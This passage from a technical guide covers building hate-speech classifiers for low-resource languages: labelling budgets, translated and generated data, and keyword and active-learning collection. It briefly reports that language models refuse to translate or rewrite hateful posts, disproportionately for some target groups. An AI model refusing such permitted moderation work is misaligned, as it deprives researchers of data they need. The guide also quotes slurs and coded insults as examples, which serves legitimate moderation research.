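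All of these curves are for yes-or-no decisions about whole posts. A more detailed task can need far more labels. *MUTEX* (2026) trained a model to mark the exact words that make an Urdu post toxic. It reached an F1 of 53.5 with 2,868 labelled posts. The biggest improvement, 3.3 points, came between 5,737 and 8,605 posts, so a team that stopped labelling at 5,737 would have missed it. The last 2,868 posts, which brought the total to 14,342, added only 0.7 points.

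### Prompting a language model instead

Prompting a large language model requires no fine-tuning, so anyone budgeting for annotation has to know how many native labels a fine-tuned classifier needs to outperform it. In *Can Prompting LLMs Unlock Hate Speech Detection across Languages?* (2025), Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser compared prompting four open models with fine-tuning XLM-T on 10 to 2,000 native labels.

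XLM-T outperformed prompting starting at 100–200 labels in Spanish, 300–400 in Hindi and 600–700 in German. In Portuguese, Arabic, French and Italian, prompting matched or beat XLM-T even at 2,000 labels. This comparison somewhat favours prompting, because it uses the best of many prompts for each language, and a team needs labelled posts to identify it. Some prompts also included up to ten labelled examples from the training data.

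Adding a few examples to the prompt often improves scores. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rose from 61.9 to 70.8 on the African datasets of Muhammad and colleagues with 20-shot prompting. For Roman Urdu (Urdu written in Latin letters), *Beyond Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an F1 of 67 with examples and 56 without. But fine-tuning did much better in an August 2026 comparison of models for Roman Urdu, *Efficient Adaptation of LLMs for Hate Speech Detection in Low-Resource Languages*, where the best score was 94.

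When prompted without examples, GPT-4o did poorly in several of the languages Bokaei and colleagues tested. It scored 55 on Persian, where a much smaller model fine-tuned on Arabic labels had reached 80. Most of the prompted models in these studies are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and stronger ones do better on at least some material. OpenAI's o3, for example, scored 89 on the Indonesian functional tests in *SEAHateCheck* (2026). The number of native labels needed to improve on prompting alone has probably risen since 2025, so it makes sense to test a current model on the first 200 labelled posts before ordering more.

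### Turning a learning curve into a budget

A learning curve shows how a classifier's score rises as its training data grows. Suppose a team trains a model on English, then fine-tunes it on random subsets of 200 labelled Spanish posts and gets the scores in the table above, 70 with 50 labels and 75 with 200. The data doubles twice between 50 and 200 labels, so each doubling adds 2.5 points on average.

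Röttger and colleagues found that the gain per doubling stays roughly constant. If so, the team can forecast its score with *N* labels as 75 + 2.5 × log₂(*N*/200). For 1,000 labels, that is 75 + 2.5 × 2.32, or 80.8. To work out the cost, assume that three annotators read each post and earn $0.20 apiece, so that one label costs $0.60. (The price is invented.)

| Native training labels | Forecast score | Actual score | Cost of the added labels | Cost per point gained |
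|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | – | 75 | $120 | – |
| 500 | 78.3 | 78 | $180 | $60 |
| 1,000 | 80.8 | 81 | $300 | $100 |
| 2,000 | 83.3 | 82 | $600 | $600 |

Most teams would stop at around 1,000 labels here, or spend the next $600 on posts from another platform or about other target groups.

The forecast works best in Spanish. For 2,000 labels, the same calculation is about 3 points too high in Hindi, 4 in Italian, 6 in Portuguese and 8 in Arabic. The curve flattens more than the rule predicts, so it is best to treat the forecast as an upper limit and recalculate it after each batch. Retraining takes little compute. In *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data*, fine-tuning a small language model took less than two hours on a single graphics card.

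Labels for tuning and testing may cost more than the training labels. Röttger and colleagues set aside 500 Spanish posts for tuning and 2,000 for testing. At these prices, labeling those posts would cost $1,500, compared with $600 for 1,000 training labels. Cutting the test set to 500 posts would save $900, but an accuracy of 80% would then have a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points either way. Doubling the training data is expected to add less than that, so the team could hardly tell whether a new batch had helped.

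The budget also depends on what share of the posts is hateful. In the Spanish dataset 41.5% are, so 1,000 labels include about 415 hateful examples. If only 10% of a team's posts were hateful, the team would have to label 4,150 to find as many, which would cost $2,490.

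## Translating or generating data instead of collecting it

Labelling posts originally written in the target language costs money, so teams often look for a cheaper substitute. They can translate labelled English posts and train on the translations, translate incoming posts into English and use an English classifier, or have a language model write the examples. In experiments so far, translated and generated training posts have usually improved classifiers much less than the same number of native posts. Translating incoming posts can work well, mainly for languages that translation software handles well and that lack a good classifier.

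### How each substitute works

To make translated data, a team runs every post in a labelled English dataset through translation software and keeps the original labels. It then fine-tunes a multilingual model on the translations as if speakers of the language had written them. The team pays for translation only once. At an invented price of $20 per million characters, translating 20,000 posts of 100 characters each would cost $40, the price of about 67 native labels at the $0.60 assumed earlier. The best argument for this method is that English datasets are large and cover many target groups. The finished classifier also classifies posts in the language without a translation service.

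In translate-then-classify, software translates each incoming post into English, and an existing English classifier scores the translation. The team needs no training data or fine-tuning, and it benefits whenever somebody releases a better English classifier. But it has to translate every post for as long as the system runs. At the same invented price, a platform with a million posts a day would spend $2,000 a day on translation.

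For generated data, a team writes a prompt, usually with a few real examples, and a language model writes more posts in the language. The prompt determines the label, so if it asks for hateful posts, the team labels whatever comes back as hateful. Generation is most attractive when English datasets lack the groups that people attack locally, since a prompt can ask for any group. It also keeps real users' posts out of the dataset. The main cost is having native speakers read the output, because nobody has confirmed that the posts are hateful or that they sound natural. (Language models can also draft functional tests or label real posts, which are separate uses.)

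### What translation does to hate speech

Much hate speech consists of slang, allusions and insults that have no direct equivalent in another language. In *Is Hate Lost in Translation?*, Chan, Nguyen and Joshi (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to translate posts from datasets on anti-LGBTQIA+ hate in Italian, Chinese and a mixture of English and Tamil. The same model then classified the translations, and native speakers helped explain its mistakes.

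| Original | Machine translation | Actual meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian *ricchione* | "a rich man" | A southern Italian slur for a gay man | Missed hate |
| Chinese 男同 | "men" | Short for "gay men" | Missed hate |
| English–Tamil, calling someone a "9" | "you are a 9 out of 10" | A coded way of calling someone transgender | Missed hate |
| English–Tamil *serpala* | A person's name | "With a slipper", in a threat to hit someone | Missed hate |
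| An Italian curse involving the Madonna | Word for word | An expression of anger, unrelated to gay people | False alarm |

A current model would probably not confuse a slur with "rich man". Coded words are likely to remain difficult, because people invent new ones and a term like "9" looks harmless.

Translation also flattens code-mixing. If a team translates English posts into standard Hindi, the classifier never sees the Hinglish that many people actually write.

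*Omnilingual MT* (2026), which covers translation for 1,600 languages, uses "deleted toxicity" for translations that are less toxic than the original and "added toxicity" for those that are more toxic. The researchers focus on added toxicity because, in their experience, users find it more of a problem. A team making hate-speech data has to worry at least as much about deleted toxicity, because a hateful post that loses its insult in translation is still labeled as hateful.

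Language models sometimes refuse to translate a post. Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Translate, then Detect*, found this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. Fine-tuning it on ordinary translation data reduced refusals in all 17 languages they tested. Annotators checked a sample of the posts that the original model had refused in five languages, and the fine-tuned model had translated every one.

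A language model's refusals may leave a dataset short of particular kinds of hate speech. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine models to rewrite hateful posts without the hate. The models refused disproportionately often when the target was a nationality, a religion or a political ideology. If they behave similarly when translating, a translated dataset will contain too few posts attacking those targets.

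Even an accurate translation can leave a post with the wrong label. In *Toxicity Classification in Ukrainian* (2024), Dementieva, Khylenko and colleagues translated English comments into Ukrainian, and some that annotators had labelled toxic in English were no longer toxic. A swear word may be milder in the other language.

Translated data also keeps the target groups of the source country. Khullar, Nkemelu and colleagues (2023), in *Hate Speech Detection in Limited Data Contexts using Synthetic Data Generation*, translated English posts about 18 groups targeted in the United States. In one post, the software left an English slur for Jews untranslated and spelled it in Hindi script. Many Hindi speakers would not recognise the word, and a classifier trained on such posts would learn nothing about caste-based insults.

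### Training on translated posts

Khullar and colleagues measured how much translated posts add in Hindi and Vietnamese. They started with 450 harmless posts and 100 hateful ones in each language, all native, and fine-tuned mBERT, an older multilingual model from Google. They then added hateful posts 50 at a time, up to 350, and tested each version on native posts. The added posts came from one of four sources:

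- More native posts
- English posts that Microsoft's translation service had translated
- Translated posts with local targets swapped in
- Posts written by BLOOM, an open language model

For the swapped posts, the team listed the groups, people and slurs in the English data. Software replaced any close match in a post with a placeholder, and the translation service translated the rest. The software then filled the placeholder with a random entry of the same kind from a list that native speakers wrote.

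The table shows macro F1 on a scale of 0 to 100. Each average covers the seven amounts of added data, and each underlying score is the mean of three runs.

| Source of the added posts | Hindi, average | Hindi, range | Vietnamese, average | Vietnamese, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.46 | – | 64.29 | – |
| Native | 87.16 | 85.76–88.48 | 65.80 | 63.31–67.44 |
| Translated | 84.74 | 84.05–85.80 | 62.97 | 62.00–63.82 |
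| Translated, local targets | 85.50 | 84.52–85.99 | 62.37 | 61.06–63.25 |
| Written by BLOOM | 84.93 | 84.25–85.35 | 63.90 | 63.47–64.48 |

In Hindi, adding 50 native posts raised the score to 85.76. The best result from translated posts barely matched that and took 200 posts, while 350 translated posts with local targets reached only 85.99. In Vietnamese, every batch of translated posts lowered the score, with or without local targets.

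The Vietnamese results are hard to interpret because adding native posts eventually stopped helping too. The score peaked at 67.44 with 200 extra native posts and fell to 63.31 with 350, below the starting score. Three runs per score may be too few to average out chance, so the small differences between the substitutes don't mean much.

The experiment's design may also have put the substitutes at a disadvantage. All the translated posts were hateful and all the harmless posts were native, so the classifier could have learned to recognise translated language instead of hate. Translating harmless posts as well can reduce this risk.

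Swapping in local targets helped in Hindi, but it produced some odd posts. In one, the random replacement made the writer accuse Bhagat Singh, an Indian revolutionary executed in 1931, of constantly appearing on their timeline. Khullar and colleagues also examined the 20 words that most influenced each classifier. In Vietnamese, names of people and groups accounted for 59% of the influence after swapping, compared with 13% after plain translation, yet the average score was slightly lower. A classifier that relies so heavily on names may flag harmless posts that mention a group.

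The gap was much larger in Ukrainian. Dementieva and colleagues fine-tuned the same multilingual model on three datasets. One was translated from English. The other two were Ukrainian tweets, one labelled using a list of swear words and the other by crowd workers. The scores are F1, from 0 to 100.

| Training data | Training posts | Score on crowd-labelled tweets | Score on translated comments | Score on keyword-labelled posts |
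|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated from English | 24,616 | 67 | 70 | 77 |
| Labelled by keyword | 12,606 | 48 | 53 | 99 |
| Labelled by crowd workers | 3,000 | 99 | 62 | 93 |

Training on the crowd-labelled data gave a score 32 points higher on the crowd-labelled tweets than training on the translations, with an eighth as many posts. A hate-speech project would probably gain less, because "toxic" in this study means containing obscene language, which is easier to learn than hate, and because the crowd-labelled training and test posts came from the same collection.

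The translations still did better than keyword labels on the tweets that crowd workers had labelled, and better than prompting two language models of the time, which scored 32 and 52. This is a reasonable case for starting with translation when a team has no native labels.

### Parallel corpora

A dataset translated into several languages forms a parallel corpus, in which every post exists in every language. In 2024, Korre and colleagues explored whether machine translation could produce one for hate speech. *When Does Hate Transfer?* cites their study among recent multilingual work. Parallel corpora appeal to researchers because they keep the content constant. When a classifier does worse on Malay than on English in separately collected datasets, the cause may be a different platform or definition of hate speech. In a parallel corpus, the two versions differ only in language and translation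 quality.

Piot and colleagues found no usable Galician or European Portuguese data, so they built a parallel corpus from 82,233 Spanish posts. They used EuroLLM, a language model for European languages, to translate the posts into Portuguese. They then used Google Translate to produce two Galician versions, one from the Spanish and one from the Portuguese, to reflect the two ways of writing Galician. The researchers call the result "synthetic data", although the software translated existing posts rather than generating new ones.

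They fine-tuned classifiers on each version and tested them on other posts from that version. The table shows macro F1 for mBERT and for Nemo, a larger language model.

| Version | mBERT, fine-tuned | Nemo, fine-tuned | Nemo, prompted without examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish original | 76 | 80 | 68 |
| Portuguese | 75 | 75 | 69 |
| Galician, from Spanish | 73 | 74 | 66 |
| Galician, from Portuguese | 73 | 72 | 67 |

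Piot and colleagues conclude that synthetic data is a practical solution for these languages. The scores do not establish this, because the Portuguese and Galician test posts are translations too. If the software consistently turns a Spanish slur into a harmless word in both the training and test posts, the classifier can still score well.

The second translation also appears to have lost some content. Software sorted each version of the posts into six main topics. One of the Spanish topics was immigration and politics, but the Galician version made from the Portuguese had no topic on immigration and gained one that the researchers labelled "Gender and Cars".

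When a team splits a parallel corpus into training and test sets, all versions of a post should go into the same set. Otherwise, a classifier could be trained on the Spanish version of a post and tested on the Galician version.

### Translating posts before classifying them

Chan and colleagues tested translate-then-classify by giving GPT-3.5 the same posts in the original language and in English translation, both without examples and after fine-tuning on the matching version. The scores are F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

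| Language | Original, no examples | Translated, no examples | Original, fine-tuned | Translated, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 60 | 54 | 84 | 74 |
| Chinese | 75 | 68 | 81 | 77 |
| English–Tamil | 36 | 32 | 54 | 40 |

Translation lowered the score every time. Without fine-tuning, recall fell from 89% to 68% in Italian, from 74% to 66% in Chinese and from 50% to 29% in English–Tamil. Precision changed less, and in English–Tamil it rose. Translation therefore mainly made the model miss more hate speech, which is consistent with the loss of slurs and coded words.

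Bell and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, reached a more favourable conclusion. They compared classifying translated posts with classifying the original text, using human-labelled posts in 17 languages. Most of the classifiers were small, publicly available models. The researchers treated toxicity and hate speech as one task because many datasets use the terms interchangeably.

The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen toxic post a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5. In the table below, "matched" classifiers were trained on data from the same source as the test posts, and "unmatched" ones on other data. Each figure is for the best combination of software the researchers tried.

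| Language | Unmatched classifier, original text | Translate-then-classify | Matched classifier, original text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Ukrainian | 0.64 | 0.85 | – |
| German | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Portuguese | 0.69 | 0.79 | – |
| Russian | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Spanish | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Levantine Arabic | 0.92 | 0.89 | – |
| Amharic | – | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Telugu | 0.43 | 0.49 | – |
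| Hindi | 0.46 | 0.44 | – |

Translation beat unmatched classifiers in 13 of 16 languages and beat matched classifiers in 3 of 7. Only nine of the 13 wins are useful evidence that translation works, because the other four are in Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, where both methods did worse than guessing.

The comparison also gives translation more chances to do well, because the researchers could pair several translation systems with several English classifiers and report the best pair. When they used one multilingual classifier throughout, translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages, so the extra chances can't explain the whole result.

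These findings conflict less with those of Chan and colleagues than they seem to. Chan and colleagues used one model that could read the original posts, so translation only removed information. Bell and colleagues mostly compared English classifiers with weak alternatives. Translation therefore makes sense when a language has only poor classifiers, but is likely to make results worse when a good model can read the posts directly.

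Translation quality also matters. Bell and colleagues held the classifiers constant and compared how much translation helped in each language. The benefit grew with the amount of web text in the language and with an automatic estimate of translation quality. Low-resource languages most need a substitute for collected data, but they tend to get the worst translations.

Amharic appears to be an exception. Its AUC was 0.99, even though the collection the researchers used has only about 280,000 Amharic web documents, compared with 406 million in Spanish. The high score is surprising because the translations came from the small Llama model. Someone should repeat the test before an Amharic project relies on the result.

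Bell and colleagues also prompted that Llama model to classify posts itself. In 6 of 7 lower-resource languages, it did worse than an ordinary English classifier given the model's translations. Much stronger language models now exist, so a team should try a current one on the original posts before paying for translation.

### Training on posts that a language model wrote

Khullar and colleagues gave BLOOM five hateful posts at a time and had it generate a sixth. Training on these posts helped slightly in Hindi and, in Vietnamese, did less damage than training on translations, possibly because BLOOM's own training data contained twice as much Vietnamese as Hindi.

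One of the generated posts complained that India had been about to lead the world until people like Prime Minister Modi ruined it. Few definitions of hate speech would cover that. The model had followed the five example posts in its prompt, which included similar political complaints. A classifier trained on the generated posts would learn to treat criticism of a politician as hate.

Khullar and colleagues also tested the Hindi classifiers on a different dataset of mixed Hindi and English posts, which they had converted to Hindi script. With only the original 100 hateful posts as hateful training examples, the classifier scored 50.81. Adding translated posts lowered the score, which fell from 45.85 to 41.49 as the team added more. With posts generated by BLOOM, it stayed between 50.91 and 51.95. The generated posts did not lower the score here, but a classifier that scores about 50 would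 be little use to a moderator.

BLOOM is a weak model by current standards, and newer models write far more fluently. Most of the newer comparisons on real test data are for other tasks, though, and they point in different directions:

- Anikina, Cegin and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Evaluation of LLM Data Generation Strategies for Low-Resource Languages*, compared generated with real training data on three tasks in 11 languages. The gap shrank to as little as 5% in some settings when the prompt included examples in the target language and the model revised its own output.
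- Mohammadi, Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Conversations, Real Results*, trained models to detect whether Italian job advertisements used inclusive language. Models trained on generated data usually did better than the alternatives on real advertisements.
- Kamath and Vajjala (2025), in *Does Synthetic Data Help Named Entity Recognition for Low-Resource Languages?*, worked on finding names of people, places and organisations in 11 languages. A small amount of human-labelled data could give far better results than a much larger amount of generated data.

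Job advertisements are formal and fairly predictable, so they are easier for a model to imitate than insults between teenagers. Hate speech also changes quickly, and a language model has learned only the slang in its training data. The result from Anikina and colleagues is encouraging, but their best method needs real examples in the language, so a team would still have to collect some posts.

Generated posts also tend to resemble one another. *PersonaHate* (2026), a study from November, notes that direct prompts and fixed templates often produce limited variety. The researchers instead have the model write as many different personas, so that the output includes open extremism as well as coded or more mainstream prejudice. They report that the data can improve classifiers. A team working in another language would still have to check whether the personas sound like local people or like Americans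 whose posts have been translated.

### Checking a translated sample

A team can find most of these problems before training. The following procedure is for labelled posts translated into the target language, but it also works for generated posts if the team skips the steps that involve the original post.

1. Translate the same 50 posts with at least two systems and ask native speakers to compare the results. Dementieva and colleagues did this with three Ukrainian speakers. They chose the system that kept more of the toxic wording, and 90% of its translations were good. For difficult varieties, people may have to help with the translation itself, as in *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025), which covers Singapore's colloquial English. Even there, implicit hate may get lost.
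2. Translate the full dataset and count the refusals, empty results and posts still in English. Break the count down by label and target group to see whether one group is disappearing.
3. Draw 100 hateful and 100 harmless translations at random. Have two native speakers who know the intended country label them under the project's own definition, without seeing the original posts or labels. Ask them also whether a local person could have written each post.
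4. Show them the originals and record the reason for every mismatch, such as a literal slur, a lost code word, a milder swear word or a foreign target.
5. Calculate how many labels survived. Suppose that 78 of the 100 hateful posts are still hateful. About 22% of the hateful labels in the whole dataset are then wrong, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. If most of the errors involve one target group, the team can drop that group or rewrite its posts. If they are spread across the dataset, it needs a better translation system or new labels.
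6. Train the classifier with and without the translated posts, several times each, and test both versions on native posts. Keep the translations only if they improve the score by more than it varies between runs.

At the earlier price of $0.20 per annotator per post, labelling the sample in step 3 would cost $80, twice as much as translating all 20,000 posts. It is still worth paying to find out before launch whether the classifier can recognise local insults.

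To check translate-then-classify, a team can use native-language posts that already have labels. It runs translations of the posts through the English classifier, runs the originals through the best model that can read the language, and compares recall for each target group. It should then read the hateful posts that only the translated route missed, since those are the most likely to have lost a slur or coded word in translation.

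## Collecting posts in the language

Translated and generated posts usually improve a classifier less than native ones, so most projects collect posts themselves. This is difficult because very few posts are hateful. *NaijaHate* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro et al., 2024), a study of Nigerian tweets, cites estimates of between 0.003% and 0.7% for large platforms.

The number of judgements a team must pay for is the number of hateful posts it wants, multiplied by the number of annotators per post and divided by the share of posts that are hateful. If 0.7% of posts are hateful, the team must read about 143,000 randomly chosen posts to find 1,000 hateful ones. With three annotators per post, that is about 429,000 judgements, which would cost about $86,000 at the $0.20 per judgement assumed earlier. If only 0.003% are hateful, the team would have to read about 33 million posts.

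Few teams can afford to label a random sample large enough to contain much hate speech, so they search for it instead. Every search method finds some kinds of hate speech more easily than others, and a classifier trained on the results is likely to miss the kinds that the search didn't find.

### Ways to raise the share of hate

| Method | How it works | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | The team searches for slurs, names of groups or controversial topics | The data lacks hate that uses none of the words |
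| Accounts | The team collects posts from people known for abuse | A few people's style and favourite targets fill the dataset |
| Manual search | Native speakers look for hateful posts and save them | Blatant hate is easiest to find, and neutral posts may be scarce |
| Active learning | A classifier scores a large pool, and annotators label posts it picks | Hate that the classifier cannot recognise stays in the pool |
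| Reuse | Annotators relabel posts from an older dataset | The old dataset's topics, dates and search terms carry over |

Keyword search takes little effort but misses some hate speech, and Tonneau and colleagues measured how much. They collected 2.2 billion tweets from 2.8 million users who gave a location in Nigeria. For training data, they chose 89 words associated with hate and 45 names for groups that Nigerians often attack, such as the Igbo, Muslims and women. They used these lists to draw 1,607 tweets, about a third of which were hateful.

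The team also had annotators label 30,000 tweets drawn at random. Only 49 were hateful, and a keyword search would have missed about 46 of them because they contained none of the keywords. With so few hateful tweets, the exact share missed is uncertain, but the estimate would have to be very far off for the keywords to catch most of the hate.

Collecting posts about a single topic or event narrows the data further. Tonneau and colleagues fine-tuned the multilingual model XLM-T on each of four datasets and tested each version on the random tweets. The scores are average precision for the hateful class, on a scale from 0 to 100 where random guessing would score about 0.16.

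| Training data | What it contains | Score on random Nigerian tweets |
|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | American English posts from Twitter and Gab | 0.6 |
| HSCodeMix | Nigerian tweets from the EndSARS protests and the 2023 presidential election | 1.9 |
| HERDPhobia | Nigerian tweets about Fulani herdsmen | 3.3 |
| NaijaHate | Nigerian tweets found by keywords and active learning | 22.5 |

HERDPhobia's posts come from Nigeria, but they include no misogyny, so a classifier trained on them detects it poorly. The classifier trained on American posts gave very high hate scores to a Hausa phrase for "how are you" because one of the words is spelled like an English slur for Jews. The comparison somewhat favours NaijaHate, since the same team labelled its training tweets and the test tweets under one guideline.

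### Letting a classifier pick the posts

Active learning starts from a small labelled sample. Tonneau and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on their keyword tweets and used it to score 100 million others by how likely they were to be hateful. Annotators then labelled 100 tweets from the highest-scoring tenth. The team added those labels to the training data, fine-tuned the model again and repeated the cycle 25 times.

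The classifier had started with keywords, but it could also find abuse that resembled the examples without using the same words. The costs below are based on three judgements per tweet at $0.20 each.

| How the team chose the tweets | Tweets labelled | Share hateful | Hateful tweets with no keyword | Cost per hateful tweet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 1,607 | 33% | 7.5% | $1.80 |
| Active learning | 2,405 | 25% | 72.5% | $2.40 |
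| Random | 29,999 | 0.16% | 93.8% | $367 |

To see whether the extra variety helped, the researchers cut the keyword set and the active-learning set to the same size and mix of classes, then trained several models on each. Models trained on the active-learning data consistently did better on the random tweets. The researchers recommend labeling a small keyword sample first and using active learning for the rest.

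Neither method came close to solving the problem. The best classifiers had an average precision of about 84 on held-out tweets from the same samples as their training data, but 34 on random tweets. If moderators read the 1% of tweets that such a classifier scored highest, about 9,200 a day in Nigeria, they would find around 60% of the hateful tweets. To find 76%, they would have to read ten times as many.

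### How AfriHate collected its tweets

Muhammad and colleagues relied on native speakers to build AfriHate and did no active learning of their own. They collected tweets from 2012 to 2023 through Twitter's free academic access, which allowed up to 10 million a month. Twitter's data service supported only Amharic and Tigrinya among their 15 languages, so they had to rely heavily on search terms to find tweets in the other 13.

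**Keywords.** The first lists came from PeaceTech Lab, Hatebase and native speakers. Because these lists turned up few hateful tweets in some languages, the researchers added the anonymous form for influencers' followers. The followers came from varied backgrounds and suggested words that the few recruited speakers might not have known or might not have wanted to say to a researcher. The final lists ranged from 36 terms in Swahili to 626 in Kinyarwanda.

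Native speakers collected all the Kinyarwanda and Twi tweets by hand, using keywords and the accounts of public figures who often posted abuse. For Swahili, the team relabelled tweets from three older datasets, on sentiment, misinformation and hate speech. It took only the negative tweets from the sentiment data, which would leave out hate written as a cheerful joke. For Nigerian Pidgin, the team reused part of NaijaHate, so the two datasets may share tweets, and anyone who trains on one and tests on the other should check for duplicates first.

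**Language identification.** A keyword search in one location can return posts in several languages, because neighbouring languages share words and people in one city speak more than one language. Existing language identification software often failed on African social media posts, where people mix languages and may write the same language in two scripts. The researchers therefore built their own identifier. They further trained AfroXLMR, a language model for African languages, on text in 511 languages, most of them low-resource, and then fine-tuned it on a dataset made for identifying African languages on social media.

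Annotators could set aside tweets in the wrong language that the software had let through, but they could not recover tweets it had wrongly removed. Heavily code-mixed tweets were probably the most likely to be wrongly removed.

Languages that share a script are particularly easy to mislabel. Belay, Azime and colleagues (2025), in *AfroXLMR-Social*, found Tigrinya text labelled as Amharic in a widely used collection, and used a separate tool for the two languages when gathering their own text.

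Keywords alone were not enough, since the Hausa tweets they returned in the pilot round were mostly neutral. A search for *aboki* returns tweets that use the word in a friendly way as well as tweets that use it as an insult. Filtering by location would not reliably separate the two, because northerners also live and tweet in the south.

For eight languages, annotators screened a new pool of tweets, and only the tweets that looked hateful or abusive went on to full labelling.

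A first pass like this can save a lot of money. If one person screened the 143,000 random posts from the earlier example and passed 4,000 of them to three annotators, the total would be 155,000 judgements instead of 429,000. This assumes that the screener recognises every hateful post. Any that a quick reader misses will never reach the annotators who might have caught them.

Crowdwork sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific had no annotators available for these languages, so the team recruited and trained native speakers. Between 3 and 11 people worked on each language, and another native speaker checked the quality of their labels.

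### How much hate the search found

AfriHate contains 90,437 tweets, of which 16,666 are hateful. Swahili, Tigrinya, Oromo and Amharic account for more than two-thirds of the hateful tweets.

| Language | Search keywords | First pass | Tweets labelled | Hateful | Share hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 36 | No | 21,092 | 3,974 | 19% |
| Tigrinya | 124 | No | 5,072 | 2,940 | 58% |
| Amharic | 162 | No | 4,958 | 2,246 | 45% |
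| Kinyarwanda | 626 | Yes | 4,722 | 1,268 | 27% |
| Twi | 106 | Yes | 3,901 | 443 | 11% |
| Hausa | 185 | Yes | 6,644 | 343 | 5% |
| Igbo | 164 | Yes | 5,003 | 251 | 5% |
| isiXhosa | 219 | Yes | 3,683 | 210 | 6% |
| Yorùbá | 177 | No | 4,879 | 150 | 3% |
| isiZulu | 149 | Yes | 4,308 | 147 | 3% |

Longer keyword lists did not reliably produce more hate speech. The Yorùbá list was almost five times as long as the Swahili one, but the Swahili team could also draw on older datasets. The first pass didn't guarantee much hate speech either, because it selected for abuse of any kind, and 43% of the isiZulu tweets are abusive but not hateful. Teams skipped this pass for languages whose pilot rounds had already turned up enough hate speech, including the languages with the highest shares of it.

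One of the two Arabic datasets has only 162 hateful tweets. The paper's tables are inconsistent about which one, but it is probably the Algerian dataset, since classifiers did much worse on it.

The Twi tweets have the opposite problem, because speakers who searched by hand found so much abuse that only 180 of the 3,901 tweets are neutral. The team kept at least 100 of these for testing, which left at most 80 for training. A classifier trained on the Twi data had an F1 of 91 for abusive tweets and 22 for neutral ones. It would probably flag a lot of harmless tweets as abuse.

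The search also affected which target groups appear. Annotators recorded 111 attacks on people over gender in isiXhosa and none in isiZulu, a closely related language spoken in the same country. The difference more likely comes from the search terms, the small number of hateful tweets, or the way the annotators recorded targets than from Zulu speakers being that much less hostile to women. Muhammad and colleagues attribute the uneven mix of targets to local politics and social dynamics, but also to selection bias that they could not avoid.

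### The objection to active learning

Muhammad and colleagues consider active learning a poor fit for under-resourced African languages because hate-speech models tend to be insensitive to cultures underrepresented in their training data. A model that has never seen a particular Twi insult is unlikely to pick out tweets that contain it. The team therefore relabelled the tweets marked as hateful or offensive when it reused NaijaHate's Pidgin tweets.

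Relabelling doesn't really address the objection, because it cannot add the tweets that the classifier left out. People had already labelled every tweet in NaijaHate, and the classifier only influenced which tweets they saw.

Keyword lists have the same weakness, and it was much worse in Nigeria. Only 7.5% of the hateful tweets in the keyword sample lacked a keyword, compared with 72.5% after active learning. But 77% of the tweets that Tonneau and colleagues collected were in English, and only about 1% each were in Hausa and Yorùbá, so their first classifier could process most of the text it scored. In Twi or Tigrinya, the first classifier might be so poor that it mostly returned posts containing the original keywords.

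A team could try a few rounds of active learning and check whether the new hateful posts contain words missing from its keyword list. If they don't, it should go back to asking speakers. Recording how each post entered the dataset takes almost no effort and makes this check possible.

### What the labels were worth

Muhammad and colleagues fine-tuned several language models on AfriHate. The best, AfroXLMR-76L, reached an average macro F1 of 78.16 when trained on all 15 languages together and 76.45 when trained on each language separately. In the experiment by Bokaei and colleagues, pooling languages had lowered performance on Persian and Malay. Pooling may have worked better here because the AfriHate datasets mostly share a platform, a set of classes and a guideline.

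GPT-4o, prompted with 20 labelled examples, averaged 70.79 according to the paper's text and 71.71 according to its results table. The fine-tuned model scored about 7 points higher than either figure.

The headline scores are probably not macro F1. In Twi, the fine-tuned model's headline score is 78.68, but its mean score across the three classes is only 63.66. The higher figure is consistent with an average that gives common classes more weight. With the classes weighted equally, the average over all the languages is 74.3 for the fine-tuned model and 68.0 for GPT-4o, so the fine-tuned model still ranks higher.

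The scores for the hateful class vary far more. They are F1, from 0 to 100.

| Language | Fine-tuned on that language | Fine-tuned on all 15 | GPT-4o, 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yorùbá | 7 | 12 | 53 |
| Algerian Arabic | 27 | 56 | 71 |
| Somali | 31 | 33 | 45 |
| isiZulu | 69 | 80 | 68 |
| Amharic | 77 | 78 | 68 |
| Tigrinya | 83 | 85 | 64 |
| isiXhosa | 66 | 72 | 38 |
| Hausa | 80 | 73 | 41 |

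GPT-4o was clearly better than the fine-tuned models at finding hate in Yorùbá, Algerian Arabic and Somali, and slightly better in Kinyarwanda and Nigerian Pidgin. The fine-tuned models did better in the other ten languages. Each figure comes from a single training run or a single prompt, and some test sets contain only about 100 hateful tweets, so differences of a few points mean little.

The Hausa result is the strongest case for collecting native data. The dataset has 343 hateful tweets, at least 100 of which went into the test set, leaving at most 243 for training. Together with the abusive and neutral tweets, these were enough to double GPT-4o's score. At three judgements per tweet and $0.20 per judgement, labelling all 6,644 Hausa tweets would cost about $4,000, not counting the first pass.

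Unlabelled posts can be useful too. Belay and colleagues gathered 3.56 million unlabelled sentences from Twitter and news sites in 14 African languages and trained AfroXLMR further on them before fine-tuning it on AfriHate. This raised the average macro F1 across 14 of the AfriHate languages from 65.2 to 69.8. Yorùbá's score rose from 53 to 78, although Hausa's fell slightly. These scores are not comparable with the ones above because Muhammad and colleagues used a different set-up. A team that labels only a small part of a large pool should therefore keep the rest, as far as the platform's terms allow.

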